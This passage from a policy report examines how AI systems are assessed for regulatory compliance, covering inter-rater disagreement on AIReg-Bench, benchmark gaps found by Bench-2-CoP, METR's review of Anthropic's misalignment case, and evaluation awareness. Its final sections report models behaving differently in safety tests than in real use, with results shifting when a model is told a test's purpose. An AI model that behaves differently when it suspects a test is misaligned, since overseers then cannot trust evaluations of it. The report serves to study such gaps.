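Because the company deliberately deceived its auditors, the case is weak evidence of how often honest manufacturers with good documentation sell dangerous products. It does show why an auditor needs to test the product as well as read its documentation. Nobody outside the company that makes a hiring tool has to test it before it goes on sale.

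Assessors may also disagree about the same file. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, with uses ranging from hiring to gas delivery. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the AI Act. Three people from a group of six with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to comply.

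The readers' agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Marino and colleagues describe this as moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Two readers with opposite leanings caused much of the disagreement, and without them the figure would have been 0.786. The widest split was over risk management under Article 9, where one reader gave a credit-scoring file a 1 and the other two gave it a 5.

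Some readers may also have missed violations. The researchers set up the language model to write violations into two-thirds of the excerpts, yet 154 of the 360 scores were high (4 or 5). The three readers gave only 120 scores in total to excerpts meant to comply, so at least 34 high scores went to excerpts meant to break the rules. In each of those cases, either the model failed to include a clear violation or the reader overlooked it.

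Language models might make the assessments cheaper and more consistent. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that an assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. They asked ten language models to score the same excerpts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human score on all but seven of the 120 excerpts. But o3 mini scored 54 percent of the excerpts higher than the human median, so a provider allowed to choose its own AI assessor could pick a lenient one.

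The systems were fictional, so nobody could check whether those with better files caused less harm. That check would require files from real systems, and Marino and colleagues found that little or no technical documentation written for the AI Act was public.

A real file can also contain a conclusion that is probably right but lacks enough evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company had not intended. The reviewers, who work for METR, relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

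The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as the report concluded, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. An inspector who checked only whether the report existed and reached a conclusion would have missed this weakness.

### Which legal risks have benchmarks?

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, could make companies' files easier to compare. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), an early attempt to match benchmarks to the AI Act, translated the Act's broad requirements into technical ones and tested 12 popular language models. It found serious shortcomings in both the benchmarks and the models.

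*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), a survey, reports that the COMPL-AI suite contained about 27 benchmarks and that no model fully complied. That result depends on the COMPL-AI researchers' reading of the EU AI Act, not a court's. The survey's table shows no technical requirement or benchmark for human agency, although the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the most capable models, collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which major developers commonly reported. The study used a language model to label each question with the abilities and tendencies it tested, from a list of 22 based on the EU's code of practice. Experts also labeled 597 of the questions to check the model's labels, and agreement was substantial.

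More than 100,000 questions concerned a model's tendency to state falsehoods. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. The researchers then identified which labels were relevant to each of the four risks that every signatory to the code must assess.

| Risk | Questions counted towards it | Questions on the most directly relevant abilities |
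|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 17 on such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight |

The count for manipulation is misleading because most of the questions it includes are about false statements and bias. Many come from exams, where the study treated any wrong answer as a falsehood. A model could do very well in a history exam and still be good at manipulating voters. The count for loss of control is similarly misleading, because 813 of its 844 questions are labelled as misalignment and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories.

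There are 56,249 questions on discrimination, but 96 percent come from one benchmark, BBQ. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous, and covers nine characteristics from a mainly Western point of view. A good score on BBQ would not show whether Alder's hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants with gaps in their employment history. To find that out, an assessor would need to run applications through the tool.

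The study counts questions without measuring their quality, and one exercise in which a model attacks a simulated network may reveal more than a thousand multiple-choice questions would. It also omits some relevant tests, including one from the biosecurity group SecureBio that it lists as used by OpenAI and Anthropic. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations. The zeros therefore don't prove that nobody tests for loss of control, but an outsider could learn almost nothing about that risk from these six benchmarks.

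### When a model suspects a test

According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, models now often identify their situation as a possible test. This makes test results a weaker guide to how models behave in use.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real tasks, where a model carrying out a long piece of work met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model will behave better when it suspects a test.

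Models' guesses about a test's purpose may explain the gap between their results in tests and in real use. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially in the other. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

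These results come from one company and one kind of task, so they don't rule out that a model could hide bad behaviour from testers. But they suggest a poor score can also mislead. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had records of real use, which an outside assessor with only a test account would not have.

### Is an imperfect test better than none?

The main defence of these tests is that a regulator can enforce and improve an imperfect test, but not a duty that nobody can check. If a model scores 85 percent, a Chinese official can point to the score and tell the company to fix it. A Korean official who thinks a developer has managed its risks badly has no such number and would have to argue about what managing a risk means. Critics can also examine a published test. Anyone can calculate the weaknesses of the 90 percent mark because TC260 wrote it down.

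This defence depends on someone improving the test, but TC260 kept the 90 percent figure unchanged from its first draft to the final standard. A weak test can also distract companies from dangers it doesn't measure.

A weak test matters more when passing it gives a company legal protection. In China, a pass gives a provider little protection, because the provider is still responsible for illegal answers. In the EU, a poor test in a cited standard could shield a company whose product harms people. On this point at least, the case for accepting imperfect tests is stronger in China.

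Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators combine benchmark scores with other evidence, such as attacks by expert testers and monitoring during use. When a company reports a serious incident, the Korean ministry or the EU's AI Office could also check which tests the system had passed and why those tests missed the problem. After enough incidents, the regulator would have some evidence of which scores predict harm.

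This would work less well for hiring tools, because rejected applicants rarely know that software caused the rejection, and so few incidents would come to light. An authority would itself have to look for the harm, for example by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in an employment gap and comparing how often each kind gets an interview.
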